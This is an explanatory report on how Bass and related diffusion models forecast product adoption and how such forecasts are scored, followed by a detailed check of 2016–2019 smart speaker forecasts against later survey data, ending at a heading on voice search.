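# How well diffusion models forecast adoption of AI assistants and agents

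## What a diffusion model predicts and how a forecast is scored

A diffusion model is an equation for how a new product spreads through a population. It forecasts how many people will have adopted the product by each future date. It is unrelated to the image-generating systems of the same name. Marketing researchers developed the best-known version in the 1960s for household durables such as televisions, and companies have since used it for products as different as wireless telephones and disposable diapers.

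Forecasters now also have to predict adoption of AI assistants, software that answers requests in ordinary language by voice or text, and of AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision between steps. Diffusion models are an obvious candidate. Judging their forecasts takes a little algebra and some agreed scoring methods.

### The S-curve and the Bass model

Penetration is the share of a stated population (persons, households or firms) that has adopted a product by a given date. For a successful product, penetration usually follows an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly, then steeply, then flattening as it nears a ceiling. Growth is fastest at the inflection point. In his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*, Everett Rogers explained this shape by differences between people. A few innovators adopt first, followed by early adopters, an early majority,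 a late majority and finally laggards. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematical literature from Rogers's account to a 1969 paper by the marketing professor Frank Bass, who replaced the five groups with two numbers.

Call F(t) the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and f(t) the speed at which that share is growing. The share still to adopt is 1 − F(t). Dividing f(t) by 1 − F(t) gives the hazard, which is the rate at which people who have not yet adopted do so at time t. Bass assumed that this rate starts at a fixed level and rises in a straight line with the number of earlier adopters:

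f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which non-adopters adopt independently of earlier adopters. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly existing adopters raise the adoption rate among non-adopters. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn attribute q to word of mouth in *The Bass Model*, a teaching note for marketing students. The equation cannot separate word of mouth from other changes that accompany growth in the number of adopters, such as falling prices or wider availability in shops, so a large fitted q is weak evidence that people are copying each other.

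Multiplying both sides by 1 − F(t) gives f(t) = (1 − F(t))(p + qF(t)). Growth is slow at the start because there are few adopters to imitate, and slow at the end because few people remain. To get F(t) itself, put everything that involves F on one side and integrate, starting from F(0) = 0. The result is

(p + qF) / (1 − F) = p · e^((p+q)t)

and solving for F gives the closed form:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) · e^(−(p+q)t))

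The growth rate f(t) is largest when F equals (q − p)/(2q), which is somewhat under half when p is small next to q. Putting that value back into the line before the closed form gives the time of peak adoption:

t = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

New adoptions peak after launch only if q is larger than p. If p is larger, adoption is fastest on the first day and slows from then on, a pattern Lilien and colleagues illustrate with blockbuster films.

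F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, so it has to end at 100%. To forecast households or sales, the forecaster multiplies F(t) by the ceiling, m, which is the number or share of people who will ever adopt.

With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year, close to the averages for past products, people who will eventually adopt do so at a rate of 3% a year at launch. Once half of them have adopted, the rate for the rest is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22% a year. New adoptions per year peak after ln(12.67)/0.41, or about 6.2 years, when 46% of eventual adopters have the product. The table gives penetration for ceilings of 40% and 80% of households.

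| Years after launch | Share of eventual adopters | Penetration if the ceiling is 40% | Penetration if the ceiling is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 15% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 33% | 13.2% | 26.5% |
| 10 | 81% | 32.5% | 65.0% |
| 15 | 97% | 38.9% | 77.7% |

Even with the correct p and q, a forecast whose ceiling is wrong by a factor of two is wrong by a factor of two in every year, though it still gives the right date for the peak. Early sales are a poor guide to the ceiling. In the lecture slides of MIT OpenCourseWare's *Demand Forecasting*, a fit to sales data that run past the peak gives a ceiling of 39.3 million units, while a fit to only four years of sales gives 17.0 million.

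Lilien and colleagues list several assumptions of the basic model: the ceiling stays constant, everyone can come into contact with everyone else, earlier adopters encourage later ones and never discourage them, and nobody buys twice. According to the MIT slides, the model also suits a product category, not a single brand. A count of all the smart speakers one company sells breaks at least two of these conditions, because it covers a single brand and includes second speakers bought by existing owners.

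### Logistic and Gompertz curves

The Bass curve has two common rivals. Setting p to zero in the hazard leaves qF(t), so that all adoption comes from imitation. The solution is the logistic curve:

F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−q(t − h)))

Here h is the date at which half of the eventual adopters have adopted. The curve is symmetrical about that date, and growth is fastest then. A logistic curve can't start from zero because its growth comes from people imitating existing adopters, so the forecaster has to begin with a few adopters.

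The Gompertz curve is F(t) = exp(−b · e^(−ct)), where b sets the starting level and c the speed. Adoption grows fastest when only 37% of eventual adopters have joined, then slows gradually as it nears the ceiling. The curve suits a product whose last buyers take much longer to adopt than its first.

The choice between a logistic and a Gompertz curve matters most when the data cover only a few years. Suppose a product has reached 5% of households in its second year and 15% in its fourth, and everyone agrees on a ceiling of 80%. A logistic curve fitted to these figures reaches 59% in year eight, while a Gompertz curve reaches 43%. Both pass exactly through the two data points, so goodness of fit gives no basis for choosing between them. Disagreement about the ceiling would be a further source of difference between forecasts.

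### Bass's forecast for colour television

Bass's paper, *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), tested the model on eleven consumer durables. Its abstract reports good predictions of the size and date of the sales peak "when applied to historical data". Bass already knew those outcomes, so the test shows that the curve can describe past products but is weaker evidence that it can forecast new ones. The paper also contains a long-range forecast for colour television sets, which later sales could prove wrong.

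According to INFORMS's *Who Is Frank M. Bass?* (1998), a profile first published by Bass's own university, Bass made the forecast in 1966, when sales were booming. The forecast put the peak in 1968, at around seven million sets or a little less, while manufacturers had built capacity for fourteen million. The date matters because the journal article appeared only in January 1969, after the peak. *Comments on "A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables"* lists a 1966 Purdue University working paper by Bass with almost the same title as the article, which supports the profile's chronology.

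Bass's forecast can be checked against official statistics rather than anyone's memory. DeMarines, Reynolds and Whitney (1977) compiled these statistics for the US International Trade Commission in *Television Receivers, Color and Monochrome, Assembled or Not Assembled*. US makers' shipments plus imports came to 5.0 million colour sets in 1967, 6.0 million in 1968, 5.9 million in 1969 and 5.4 million in 1970. If Bass's forecast is taken as seven million, he had the peak year right but the level about 16% too high.

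Sales then recovered, and by the same measure they passed the 1968 level in 1971, at 6.9 million, and reached 9.0 million in 1973. Total sales therefore did not peak in 1968. The Bass model covers only first purchases, but the official totals also include replacements and second sets, so the later rise does not refute the forecast. Repeat buying does not seem to explain everything, though. *Evolutionary Model of a Anonymous Consumer Durable Market* (2013) fits US first purchases of colour sets with a small Bass-type wave around 1958 and a larger Gompertz wave after it. The fit leaves a large swing around 1972 unexplained, which the paper attributes to a probable change in price.

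Another forecast from the time gives some sense of how hard the problem was. Ward (1966), in *The Color Television Industry*, projected sales of 6.5 to 7.0 million colour sets for 1967. Actual sales were 5.0 million, so the projection was between 29% and 39% too high. In 1967 Time reported that estimates for the year had fallen by a million sets, which the industry attributed to consumer uncertainty, tight money and talk of higher taxes. A Bass equation includes none of these factors. Bass's forecast was also too high, but it placed the turning point in sales in the right year, which was the commercially important part.

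The profile also says that some manufacturers went out of business after the peak. The US Tariff Commission's *Television Receivers and Certain Parts Thereof* (1971) reports that the number of US television makers fell from 20 in 1968 to 15 in early 1971, and that several were running at about half of capacity in 1970. But these closures are poor evidence for or against the forecast, because imports, the subject of the investigation, were rising fast in the same years, and the figures include black-and-white sets.

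### Scoring a single number

Two measures are enough to score most published forecasts. The ratio error is the forecast divided by the outcome, and the percentage-point error is the forecast minus the outcome when both are penetrations. A forecast of 4% against an outcome of 2% has a ratio of 2 and misses by 2 points, while a forecast of 80% against 60% has a ratio of only 1.33 but misses by 20 points. The ratio is more informative for young products, where a few points can be the whole market. The percentage-point error is more informative near the ceiling, because a large miss there can still give a ratio close to 1.

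RCA's videodisc player, a cautionary case in the MIT slides, shows that an early score can hide a much larger error in the long-range forecast. RCA expected to sell 200,000 players in 1981 and sold 100,000, a forecast-to-actual ratio of 2. It also forecast that 30% to 50% of American households would own a player within ten years. Cumulative sales stood at 500,000 in 1984, and RCA withdrew the product in 1986 with a loss of $580 million. The first-year error was ordinary, but the ten-year forecast failed to anticipate that the product would be withdrawn. Both forecasts came from RCA's market research rather than a diffusion model, so the errors reflect on the company's judgement and are not evidence against the Bass equation.

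The usual measure of error across several forecasts is the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average size of the misses, each expressed as a percentage of the actual outcome. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) uses it in a backtest, which compares a forecast made with only the data available at a past date with what followed. A Bass model fitted to early adoption of home solar systems missed the number of new adopters in later quarters by 47% on average. A model of households' individual decisions that included costs and future prices missed by 16%. The paper attributes the Bass model's error to the early stage of the market, when adoption had not yet taken the S shape that the Bass equation needs. The fitted coefficients are consistent with that explanation, since they imply a peak in new adopters about 24 years after the start.

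The 47% error applies to new adopters in each quarter, which is a stricter test than cumulative adoption. In the worked example above, fewer than 3% of eventual adopters join in the busiest quarter, so missing that quarter by 47% shifts cumulative adoption by only a little over 1% of the ceiling. Errors in the same direction add up over time, but a forecaster can still make the same curve look much more accurate by reporting cumulative adoption. Two forecasts are therefore comparable only if both are scored on the same quantity.

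### Scoring a probability

The Bass equation gives a single number for each date, with no range around it. Langrené and colleagues describe a version by Niu (2002) in which each purchase happens at random, at the rate set by the Bass hazard. As the number of potential buyers grows, this random process converges to the ordinary Bass curve, so in a market of millions of households, randomness in individual decisions adds almost no uncertainty about the total. A realistic range has to come from uncertainty about p, q and the ceiling, and about whether the curve has the right shape.

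A prediction interval is a range with a stated probability of containing the future value. An 80% interval for penetration in 2030 might run from 10% to 50%, with a 10% chance of an outcome below that range and a 10% chance of one above it. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the actual outcome. A forecaster is well calibrated if their 80% intervals have coverage of about 80% and the same holds at other stated probabilities.

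Coverage alone is easy to game. A forecaster could give an interval of 0% to 100% eight times in ten and an absurd one the other two times, and score a perfect 80%. What one wants is a score that rewards narrow ranges when they are right and punishes them when they are wrong. The pinball loss does this. It applies to a quantile, a value x that the forecaster says the outcome has probability a of falling below. If the outcome is y, the loss is:

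- a × (y − x) when the outcome is at or above x
- (1 − a) × (x − y) when the outcome is below x

A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% as the value that penetration has a 90% chance of staying under. If penetration turns out to be 35%, the score is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If it turns out to be 20%, the score is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, although the miss is twice as large, because the forecaster had said that penetration would probably be below 30%.

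The pinball loss is a proper score, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected loss by stating what they believe. If a forecaster raises x slightly, the loss falls by a times the increase when the outcome lies above x, and rises by (1 − a) times the increase when it lies below. The expected fall and the expected rise are equal only when the outcome has probability a of lying below x, so reporting a higher or lower number makes the expected loss larger.

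The table illustrates the trade-off with two hypothetical forecasters, who each give a 10% quantile, a median and a 90% quantile for penetration in the same year. It shows each forecaster's total loss over the three quantiles.

| Forecaster | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Total loss if outcome is 31% | Total loss if outcome is 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 25% | 30% | 35% | 1.5 | 14.0 |
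| Wide | 10% | 28% | 50% | 5.5 | 9.0 |

The narrow forecast scores clearly better if the outcome is 31% and clearly worse if it is 18%. The pinball loss for the median is half the absolute error, so a published single-number forecast can be scored on the same scale if we treat the number as a median. Most companies do not say whether it is one.

A single outcome can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. A calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time, while an overconfident forecaster's might contain it only 50% of the time. If one interval contains the outcome, the odds that it came from the calibrated forecaster rise by a factor of only 1.6 (0.8/0.5). Bass's successful forecast of the 1968 peak is similar but weaker evidence, because Bass stated no probability.

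Ten separate forecasts make it easier to tell a well-calibrated forecaster from an overconfident one. The well-calibrated forecaster has a 3% chance of getting five or fewer right, compared with 62% for the overconfident one. With a hundred forecasts, the well-calibrated forecaster's measured coverage would typically be within about four points of 80%.

Those calculations assume that the forecasts succeed or fail independently, but adoption forecasts often don't. Ten yearly forecasts from one fitted curve all share a ceiling. If that ceiling is too high, most of the forecasts will be too high, so the ten amount to little more than one test. A useful set of forecasts needs to cover many different products, ideally from different periods and markets.

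The test data also need to include failed products, such as the RCA videodisc. Lilien and colleagues warn that most past adoption data describe innovations that succeeded, so a forecast built on them will favour any new product. They add that little is known about the sales patterns of failures. Rogers's best-known example of a failure, which Langrené and colleagues retell, is the Dvorak keyboard, a more convenient layout from 1932 that never displaced QWERTY. A model's intervals could look well calibrated on successes such as refrigerators and televisions and still be far too optimistic for a product whose success is in doubt.

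### Owning, trying, using and delegating

A forecast's score is less meaningful when the data measure something somewhat different from what was forecast, as they often do for AI assistants. In the Bass model, adoption is a single event. For a television, that event is the first purchase, which is fairly easy to count. For a smart speaker, it could be buying the device, speaking to it once, or speaking to it every week.

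Suppliers ship 50 smart speakers to a hypothetical town of 100 households and 250 people, and 15 of the speakers go to homes that already have one. Household penetration is therefore 35%. If 60 people talk to a speaker in a typical week, weekly use is 24% of people. A journalist could accurately report adoption as 50 speakers per 100 homes, 35% of homes or 24% of people. An analyst who forecast shipments correctly but used them to predict that 50% of homes would have a speaker would have a ratio error of 1.43.

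Trying a product is an even looser measure of adoption, since someone can try a free chatbot in a minute without buying it or planning to return. Like F(t), the share of people who have ever tried a product can only rise in a fixed population, whereas weekly use can fall. Langrené and colleagues describe an extension of the Bass model by Guarnera and Sebastiani (2019) that lets adopters stop. With the same p and q as in the worked example, if 10% of users give up each year and rejoin the pool of possible adopters, use levels off at 76% of the ceiling. If 20% give up each year, it levels off at 54%. A forecaster who fits a curve to "ever tried" and reads it as regular use will therefore overestimate use, and the error will be larger for products people like less.

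Delegating work is a further step, and the one that matters most for AI agents. A person who asks an assistant for a recipe every day has not handed over a task of several steps. A firm may pay for an agent that only a handful of its employees trust with real work, yet it would count fully as an adopter in a survey of whether firms "use AI agents". Each of these measures has its own ceiling and grows at its own speed, so a good forecast of one can be a bad forecast of another. The forecasts for smart speakers mostly concerned units shipped and households owning a device, which are the easiest to check.

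## Smart speaker forecasts from 2016 to 2019 and what happened

A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with a microphone and a voice assistant. Amazon introduced the Echo in 2014, and within two years research firms were forecasting adoption for the whole category. Most of the target dates have now passed. The earliest forecast was far too low, but most of the later ones, made after sales took off, were too high by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2.

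### Gartner's forecast for 2020

In October 2016 the research firm Gartner (2016) forecast that 3.3% of households worldwide would adopt a speaker with a virtual personal assistant by 2020. It expected spending on these speakers to reach $2.1 billion that year, up from $360 million in 2015, when nearly all the money went on the Echo. Gartner also forecast that 75% of adopting households would have one speaker, 20% would have two, and 5% would have three or more.

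Kozak, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, put worldwide sales revenue at $11.3 billion in 2020. The ratio of Gartner's spending forecast to that figure is 0.19, so the forecast was too low by a factor of more than five. Kozak also gives total revenue as $3.2 billion, without explaining the difference. Omdia counted 154 million speakers shipped in 2020, which works out at $73 a speaker for the larger figure and $21 for the smaller. The larger figure is much more plausible for a full year, because TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker and Screen Vendor & OS Value Market Share* puts wholesale revenue at just over $2 billion in the first quarter of 2023 alone, at an average of $61 a device. Even if $3.2 billion were right, Gartner's forecast would have been a third too low.

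The error looks less extraordinary when expressed as an annual growth rate. Gartner's figures imply growth of 42% a year, which multiplies spending by 5.8 over five years. If Omdia's figure for 2020 is comparable with Gartner's for 2015, actual spending roughly doubled every year, which multiplies it by about 32.

The household forecast is harder to score because Omdia counted devices, not households. Omdia put the worldwide installed base, the number of speakers in place, at 338.9 million in 2020. The world had roughly 2.2 billion households at the time, assuming 7.8 billion people and about 3.5 people per household. Gartner's forecast of 3.3% of households was therefore about 73 million, and its split of those households between one, two and three speakers implies about 94 million devices. Omdia's figure was 3.6 times as large.

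The share of households that owned a speaker depends on how many speakers each owner had. The installed base would cover 12% of the world's households at Gartner's average of 1.3 speakers per owner, but only 6% at 2.5. Gartner's forecast of 3.3% was therefore between a quarter and a little over half of the true figure.

Gartner also seems to have underestimated repeat buying. It expected 25% of households with a smart speaker to have more than one. In the United States, 52% of owners already had more than one in December 2018, according to an NPR and Edison Research survey reported in PhoneArena's *While the number of smart speakers in U.S. households rose 78%*. Among owning households, the share was also 52% in 2024, based on counts in *Electronics in U.S. homes, by climate region, 2024* (2026), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). This is weaker evidence of an error than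 the spending figures, because Gartner's forecast covered the whole world and owners elsewhere may have bought fewer speakers.

In August 2017, Gartner (2017) revised its spending forecast to $3.52 billion by 2021. It estimated that spending had doubled to $720 million in 2016. The new forecast started from that higher level but implied growth of 37% a year, slightly less than the earlier forecast. Gartner expected a temporary slowdown in 2018 as lighting systems and Wi-Fi equipment acquired voice assistants. MacTech (2017) reported that Juniper, another research firm, estimated people were already spending $2.5 billion on smart audio devices in 2017. If that estimate is right, the market passed Gartner's original figure for 2020 about three years early.

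### How the forecast became "75% of US households"

Many people in the radio and voice industries saw a different version of this forecast. In 2017 the trade site Voicebot published *Gartner Predicts 75% of US Households will Have Smart Speakers by 2020*, which credited the 75% figure to the trade publication Inside Radio. The article also repeated Inside Radio's report that 20% of households would have two devices and 5% would have three or more.

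Those two numbers and the 75% add up to 100% because Gartner was dividing up the households that owned a speaker. Someone had turned "75% of owning households will have one speaker" into "75% of households will have a speaker", and had applied a global forecast to the United States. Voicebot took the figure from Inside Radio, so the mistake probably happened there or earlier.

Comparing household counts would have exposed the error. Voicebot expected the United States to have 123.8 million households at the end of 2020, and 75% of those is 93 million, which is more than the 73 million or so households with a smart speaker that Gartner actually forecast worldwide.

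Voicebot instead started from Edison's finding that 7% of US households had a smart speaker in early 2017, and calculated that ownership would have to grow by 81% a year to reach 75%. It then used the 75% figure to estimate that Americans would own 138 million smart speakers by the end of 2020 and that 258 million consumers would have access to one.

Radio World (2017) and IBJ's *Is radio smart enough to keep up with speakers?* later attributed Gartner's 75% forecast to Edison Research. The confusion may have arisen because Voicebot's article had put the 75% next to Edison's 7%.

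The best outcome figure for 2020 comes from a government survey of household energy use, in which EIA (2022) found that about 40 million of 123.5 million American homes, or 32%, had a smart speaker. The misquoted forecast was 2.3 times the outcome, an error of 43 percentage points. Scoring Gartner on the version in the trade press would make its forecast look far too high, when the forecast it actually made was far too low.

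### Forecasts of US ownership

Adobe made the shortest-range forecast, predicting in September 2018 that 48% of US consumers would own a smart speaker after the holiday season. *Nearly Half of American Households Will Own a Smart Speaker by 2019* (Morris, 2018) reported this as a share of households, but Adobe had surveyed 1,000 adults and was forecasting a share of consumers (MediaPost, *Smart Speaker Ownership Heading To 48% Of Consumers By End Of Year*, 2018).

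Adobe's method can be reconstructed from its survey. In August 2018, 32% of respondents owned a smart speaker. Of those who didn't, 23% planned to buy one that year, according to TechSpot (2018). These planned buyers were about 16% of all respondents, so owners and planned buyers together made up 48%. Adobe assumed that everyone who planned to buy a speaker would do so.

Adobe (2019) repeated the survey in February 2019 and found that 36% of consumers owned a smart speaker, 12 points below the forecast of 48% (a forecast-to-actual ratio of 1.33). Ownership had risen by 4 points, about a quarter of the expected 16. With about 1,000 people in each survey, the true rise could have been anywhere from zero to about 8 points, which is still only half of what Adobe expected. The forecast also left out people who would receive a speaker as a gift, which should have made it too low.

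In November 2017, Juniper forecast that over 70 million US households, or 55%, would have a smart speaker by 2022, as reported in Digital TV News' *Amazon Echo & Google Home to be in over 50% of US* (2017). In 2024, 47 million households, or 36%, had one, according to EIA's *More U.S. homes used LEDs over other bulb types for indoor lighting* (2026). The forecast for 2022 was therefore 1.5 times the actual number two years later.

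Juniper also expected more than 175 million devices in those homes, or 2.5 per household. EIA counted 22.7 million homes with one speaker, 11.2 million with two and 13.3 million with three or more in 2024. The total was 85 million speakers if the last group had exactly three each, or 112 million if they averaged five. Juniper's forecast was too high in either case, and most or all of the error may have come from overestimating the number of households.

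Juniper's worldwide forecast was either much too low or much too high, depending on what it meant. GeekWire reported it as sales of 256 million smart speakers "by 2022". If that was a running total, sales had passed it by 2020, when Omdia put the installed base at 339 million. If it meant sales during 2022, it was more than twice the 116 million that the research firm IDC estimated for that year.

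Juniper did better at forecasting revenue than US household ownership. It expected smart audio devices to bring in over $10 billion in 2022, and by Omdia's count smart speakers alone had already brought in that much in 2020. Revenue can grow without more US households owning a speaker, because it also includes second speakers and sales in other countries.

In April 2019 another firm, Strategy Analytics, forecast that more than half of US homes would have a smart speaker by late 2020, according to Digital TV News' *Majority of US homes to have a Smart Speaker next year* (2019). EIA's figure for late 2020 was 32%, so this forecast was also too high by a factor of about 1.5, even though it looked less than two years ahead.

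The highest forecast came from Loup Ventures, an investment firm, in June 2019. According to *Loup Ventures Says 75% of U.S. Households Will Have Smart Speakers*, the firm estimated that 28% of US households had a smart speaker at the end of 2018 and expected 75% to have one by 2025. EIA found that 36% had one in late 2024, so the forecast was 2.1 times the measured share.

Loup's short-term forecast was much better. It expected a third of US households to own a smart speaker by the end of 2019, according to radioinfo's *One third of US households will have a smart speaker this year* (2019). Edison found that 27% of people aged 12 and over owned one in its 2020 survey, and EIA found 32% of households did by the end of that year. Loup's forecast was a few points too high, or about a year early. Its long-range forecast was wrong because it expected ownership to rise from 33% to 75% over the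 next six years. That is 7 points a year, faster than the 5 points Loup expected in 2019 itself. EIA's figures rose only from 32% to 36% between 2020 and 2024.

A forecast of 75% implies a ceiling of at least 75%, but growth in ownership slowed at about half that level. The one-year forecast would have looked much the same with a ceiling of 40%, so neither the higher ceiling nor the slowdown was visible in it.

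### Forecasts of shipments

In November 2018, IDC forecast worldwide smart speaker shipments of 99.8 million in 2018 and 230.5 million in 2022 (*Smart Assistants*), which implied growth of 23% a year. IDC's *Smart Home Shipments Forecast to Decline Slightly in 2022 with Modest Growth*, published in the last days of 2022, estimated that year's shipments at 116.4 million. The 2018 forecast for 2022 was almost exactly twice that estimate, and growth had averaged about 4% a year.

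IDC's analysts blamed inflation and supply problems, but one of them, Jitesh Ubrani, also said the shine had "largely worn off" in the United States and China. By then IDC expected only 132.9 million shipments in 2026. IDC's *Shipments of Smart Home Devices Fell in 2022* (2023) gave a slightly lower forecast of 130.9 million for 2027.

Other firms count more speakers than IDC does, so the size of IDC's forecast error depends on whose count is used. TechInsights put shipments of smart speakers and displays at 148 million in 2024, down 4%, which implies about 154 million in 2023. TechInsights' *Smart Speaker and Smart Display Shipment and Installed Base Forecast* had forecast a fall of 7% in 2023. If that fall happened, shipments in 2022 were around 166 million, and IDC's forecast would be 1.4 times actual shipments, compared with 2.0 times by IDC's own count.

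Sales estimates differ much more for 2019 than for 2020. For 2020, Omdia reported 154 million units, Strategy Analytics' *Global Smart Speaker Sales Cross 150 Million Units for 2020* gives over 150 million, and *Alexa, tell me about the smart speaker market in 2021* (Paxton, 2021) gives 166.2 million. But Omdia also reported 58% growth in 2020, which implies about 97 million units in 2019, while Strategy Analytics counted 146.9 million that year. Strategy Analytics had forecast more than 134 million for 2019, which was 9% too low by its own count but nearly 40% too high by Omdia's implied figure.

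Strategy Analytics also forecast 280 million for 2024, 1.9 times the 148 million that TechInsights counted. Loup forecast 291 million for 2025. The published summary of Loup's forecast gives this number as US sales, but that would mean more than two new speakers per American household in one year, so it must refer to a much wider market. It may exclude China, where Loup expected another 118 million. This report scores the forecast as if the 291 million includes China, because that lower reading is more favorable to Loup.

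No final count for 2025 is exactly comparable with Loup's forecast. TechInsights' *Smart Speaker and Smart Display Shipment and Installed Base Forecast* (2025) projected 154.3 million for the year. That was probably too high, judging by the title of TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026), which forecasts a further 6% fall in 2026. If the outcome was about 150 million, Loup's forecast of 291 million was 1.9 times the outcome, or 2.7 times if China's 118 million should be added to the forecast.

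The table brings the main forecasts together and scores those for US households against EIA's surveys.

| Forecaster and date | Horizon | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, October 2016 | 2020 | Households worldwide | 3.3% | Roughly 6% to 12% | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Gartner, October 2016 | 2020 | Spending worldwide | $2.1 billion | $11.3 billion | 0.19 |
| Gartner as misquoted, 2017 | 2020 | US households | 75% | 32% | 2.3 |
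| Juniper, November 2017 | 2022 | US households | 55% | 36% (late 2024) | 1.5 |
| Adobe, September 2018 | End of 2018 | US consumers | 48% | 36% (Adobe, February 2019) | 1.3 |
| IDC, November 2018 | 2022 | Shipments worldwide | 230.5 million | 116.4 million | 2.0 |
| Strategy Analytics, April 2019 | Late 2020 | US households | Over 50% | 32% | 1.5 |
| Strategy Analytics, April 2019 | 2024 | Shipments worldwide | 280 million | 148 million | 1.9 |
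| Loup, June 2019 | 2025 | US households | 75% | 36% (late 2024) | 2.1 |
| Loup, June 2019 | 2025 | Shipments worldwide | 291 million | About 150 million | 1.9 |

Shipments are a poor guide to the number of new owners. Omdia counted 72.9 million smart speakers shipped to North America in 2020, 71% more than in 2019. Voicebot's survey for *U.S. Smart Speaker Growth Flat Lined in 2020* (2021) found that the number of adult owners in the United States barely grew that year, and that the vast majority of speakers sold went to people who already had one. Edison found a larger rise, but still only about 17 million new owners.

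### How the choice of survey changes the verdict

EIA's survey is the obvious one to check household forecasts against because it counts households and had 16,676 respondents in 2024. But other surveys are better known in the industry, and their results don't all match.

Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial* (2026), an annual survey of media habits, reports that 35% of Americans aged 12 and over owned a smart speaker in both 2022 and 2025, and 39% did in January 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) reports that 35% of adults had one in February 2026. The market research firm Parks Associates found much higher ownership, with 51% of US internet households owning a smart speaker or smart display in 2025 (Advanced Television's *Research*, 2025) and half in August 2026 (Advanced Television's *Research*, 2026).

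The next table scores the three best-known US forecasts on each measure. It uses the survey closest to the year being forecast, with its figure in brackets. Pew's 2026 figure stands in for both 2022 and 2025, which slightly favours the forecasters because ownership had extra time to grow.

| Forecast | Ratio on Edison | Ratio on Pew | Ratio on Parks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe: 48% by the end of 2018 | 2.1 (23%, 2019) | 1.9 (25%, June 2019) | About 1.5 (nearly a third, end of 2018) |
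| Juniper: 55% by 2022 | 1.6 (35%, 2022) | 1.6 (35%, February 2026) | 1.1 (51%, 2025) |
| Loup: 75% by 2025 | 2.1 (35%, 2025) | 2.1 (35%, February 2026) | 1.5 (51%, 2025) |

The accuracy of Juniper's forecast depends on which measure is used. It was only 4 points above Parks's figure, which most people would call good for a five-year forecast, though that figure came from three years after the target date. It was 20 points above Edison's. Loup's forecast was too high on all three measures, by at least 24 points. Edison's figure jumped to 39% in 2026, but using it would lower the ratio of Loup's forecast to measured adoption only to 1.9.

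Adobe comes out worse on every outside measure than on its own, where the ratio was 1.3, because its surveys showed higher ownership than others did. Adobe put ownership at 32% in August 2018. Four months later, NPR and Edison found that 21% of adults owned a smart speaker, and Pew Research Center found 25% in June 2019. Much of Adobe's error on the outside measures was therefore present before it made any forecast.

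Parks's estimate is much higher than the rest. Parks counts only households with internet access, but this explains very little of the difference. EIA's tables show that 127.3 million of 132.5 million homes had internet access in 2024. Even if every home with a smart speaker was among them, counting only those homes would raise ownership from 36% to just 37%.

Counting people instead of households doesn't seem to matter much either. A survey could count one owner or four for a speaker shared by a family of four, depending on the question and who answers. But Edison's and Pew's surveys of people come within a few percentage points of EIA's survey of households.

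Displays are a more promising explanation. Parks Associates defines a smart display as a smart speaker with a screen, but some owners may answer no when a survey asks about smart speakers. Displays would explain the whole gap only if about 14% of internet households owned a display but no ordinary speaker, and all of them told EIA that they had no smart speaker. Those households would be more than a quarter of the owners Parks counted. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in who takes part in the surveys.

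Omdia's figures are higher still in the early years. It put US penetration at 36% in 2017 and 52% in 2021, according to Digital TV News' *Smart speaker shipments exceeded 33 million in 2Q 2022* (2022). EIA found a lower level in 2020 than Omdia reported for 2017, and nothing else suggests that ownership fell in those three years, so Omdia must have been measuring something different. Strategy Analytics' forecast of a majority by late 2020 was about right by Omdia's measure, but EIA's survey is better evidence of how many homes had a speaker.

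In September 2018, Parks made one of the more restrained forecasts of the period, that 47% of US broadband households would have a smart speaker by 2022 (Digital TV News, *Smart speakers with voice assistants to be in 47% of U.S. broadband*, 2018). Parks' own figures of 51% in 2025 and half in 2026 suggest that the forecast was close, but on EIA's measure it was too high by a factor of about 1.3.

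Parks's own survey series is probably the fairest test of its forecast, because the forecast was meant to predict that series. *U.S. smart speaker sales will exceed 64 million in 2022* (Digital TV News, 2019) reports that Parks found speakers in nearly a third of broadband households at the end of 2018. Its forecast then required growth of about 14 percentage points in four years, while Loup's required 47 points in seven. Parks's lower growth expectations account for much of its better score, whichever survey is used.

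### What the forecasters disclosed

Of these forecasters, only Adobe published enough figures for readers to reproduce its forecast, which added buying plans to current ownership. Loup published a year-by-year sales model from 2014 to 2025 but didn't include reasons for the growth it projected. IDC credited its tracker to "proprietary tools and research processes". Gartner, Juniper, Strategy Analytics and Parks announced their numbers without describing a method, although some sold fuller reports to clients.

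None of the seven forecasters published a prediction interval with these forecasts, so their calibration can't be measured, and readers couldn't tell whether Loup considered 36% in 2025 nearly impossible or just a bad case. Even a range from half to twice the forecast would have missed the outcome by a long way for Gartner's spending forecast. For Loup's forecast of US households, that range would have started at 37.5%, just above what EIA found.

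The direction of the errors is informative even without intervals. The table has six forecasts from 2017 to 2019 that looked more than a year ahead, excluding the Parks forecast, which may or may not have been too high depending on which survey is used. All six were too high. If they were independent medians, each with an even chance of being too high, all six would be too high about 1.6% of the time. But they were not independent, because the forecasters were all looking at the same product during the same boom, and two firms made four of the six forecasts. The six are better counted as one or two large mistakes about when growth would slow.

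No public description of these forecasts mentions the Bass model or any other diffusion model. Some of the firms may have used one privately and set the adoption ceiling too high. Others may have extended recent growth by hand or relied on conversations with manufacturers. The record is good evidence that published smart speaker forecasts were unreliable beyond a year or so, but it doesn't show whether the Bass model would have done better or worse.

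## Forecasts for voice search and voice shopping

Two other well-known forecasts from this period were about voice use rather than speaker ownership. One was that people would speak half of all searches by 2020. The other was that Americans would spend $40 billion a year through smart speakers by 2022. Both were probably far too high, although nobody measured the outcomes as carefully as EIA measured ownership.

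### Half of all searches by 2020

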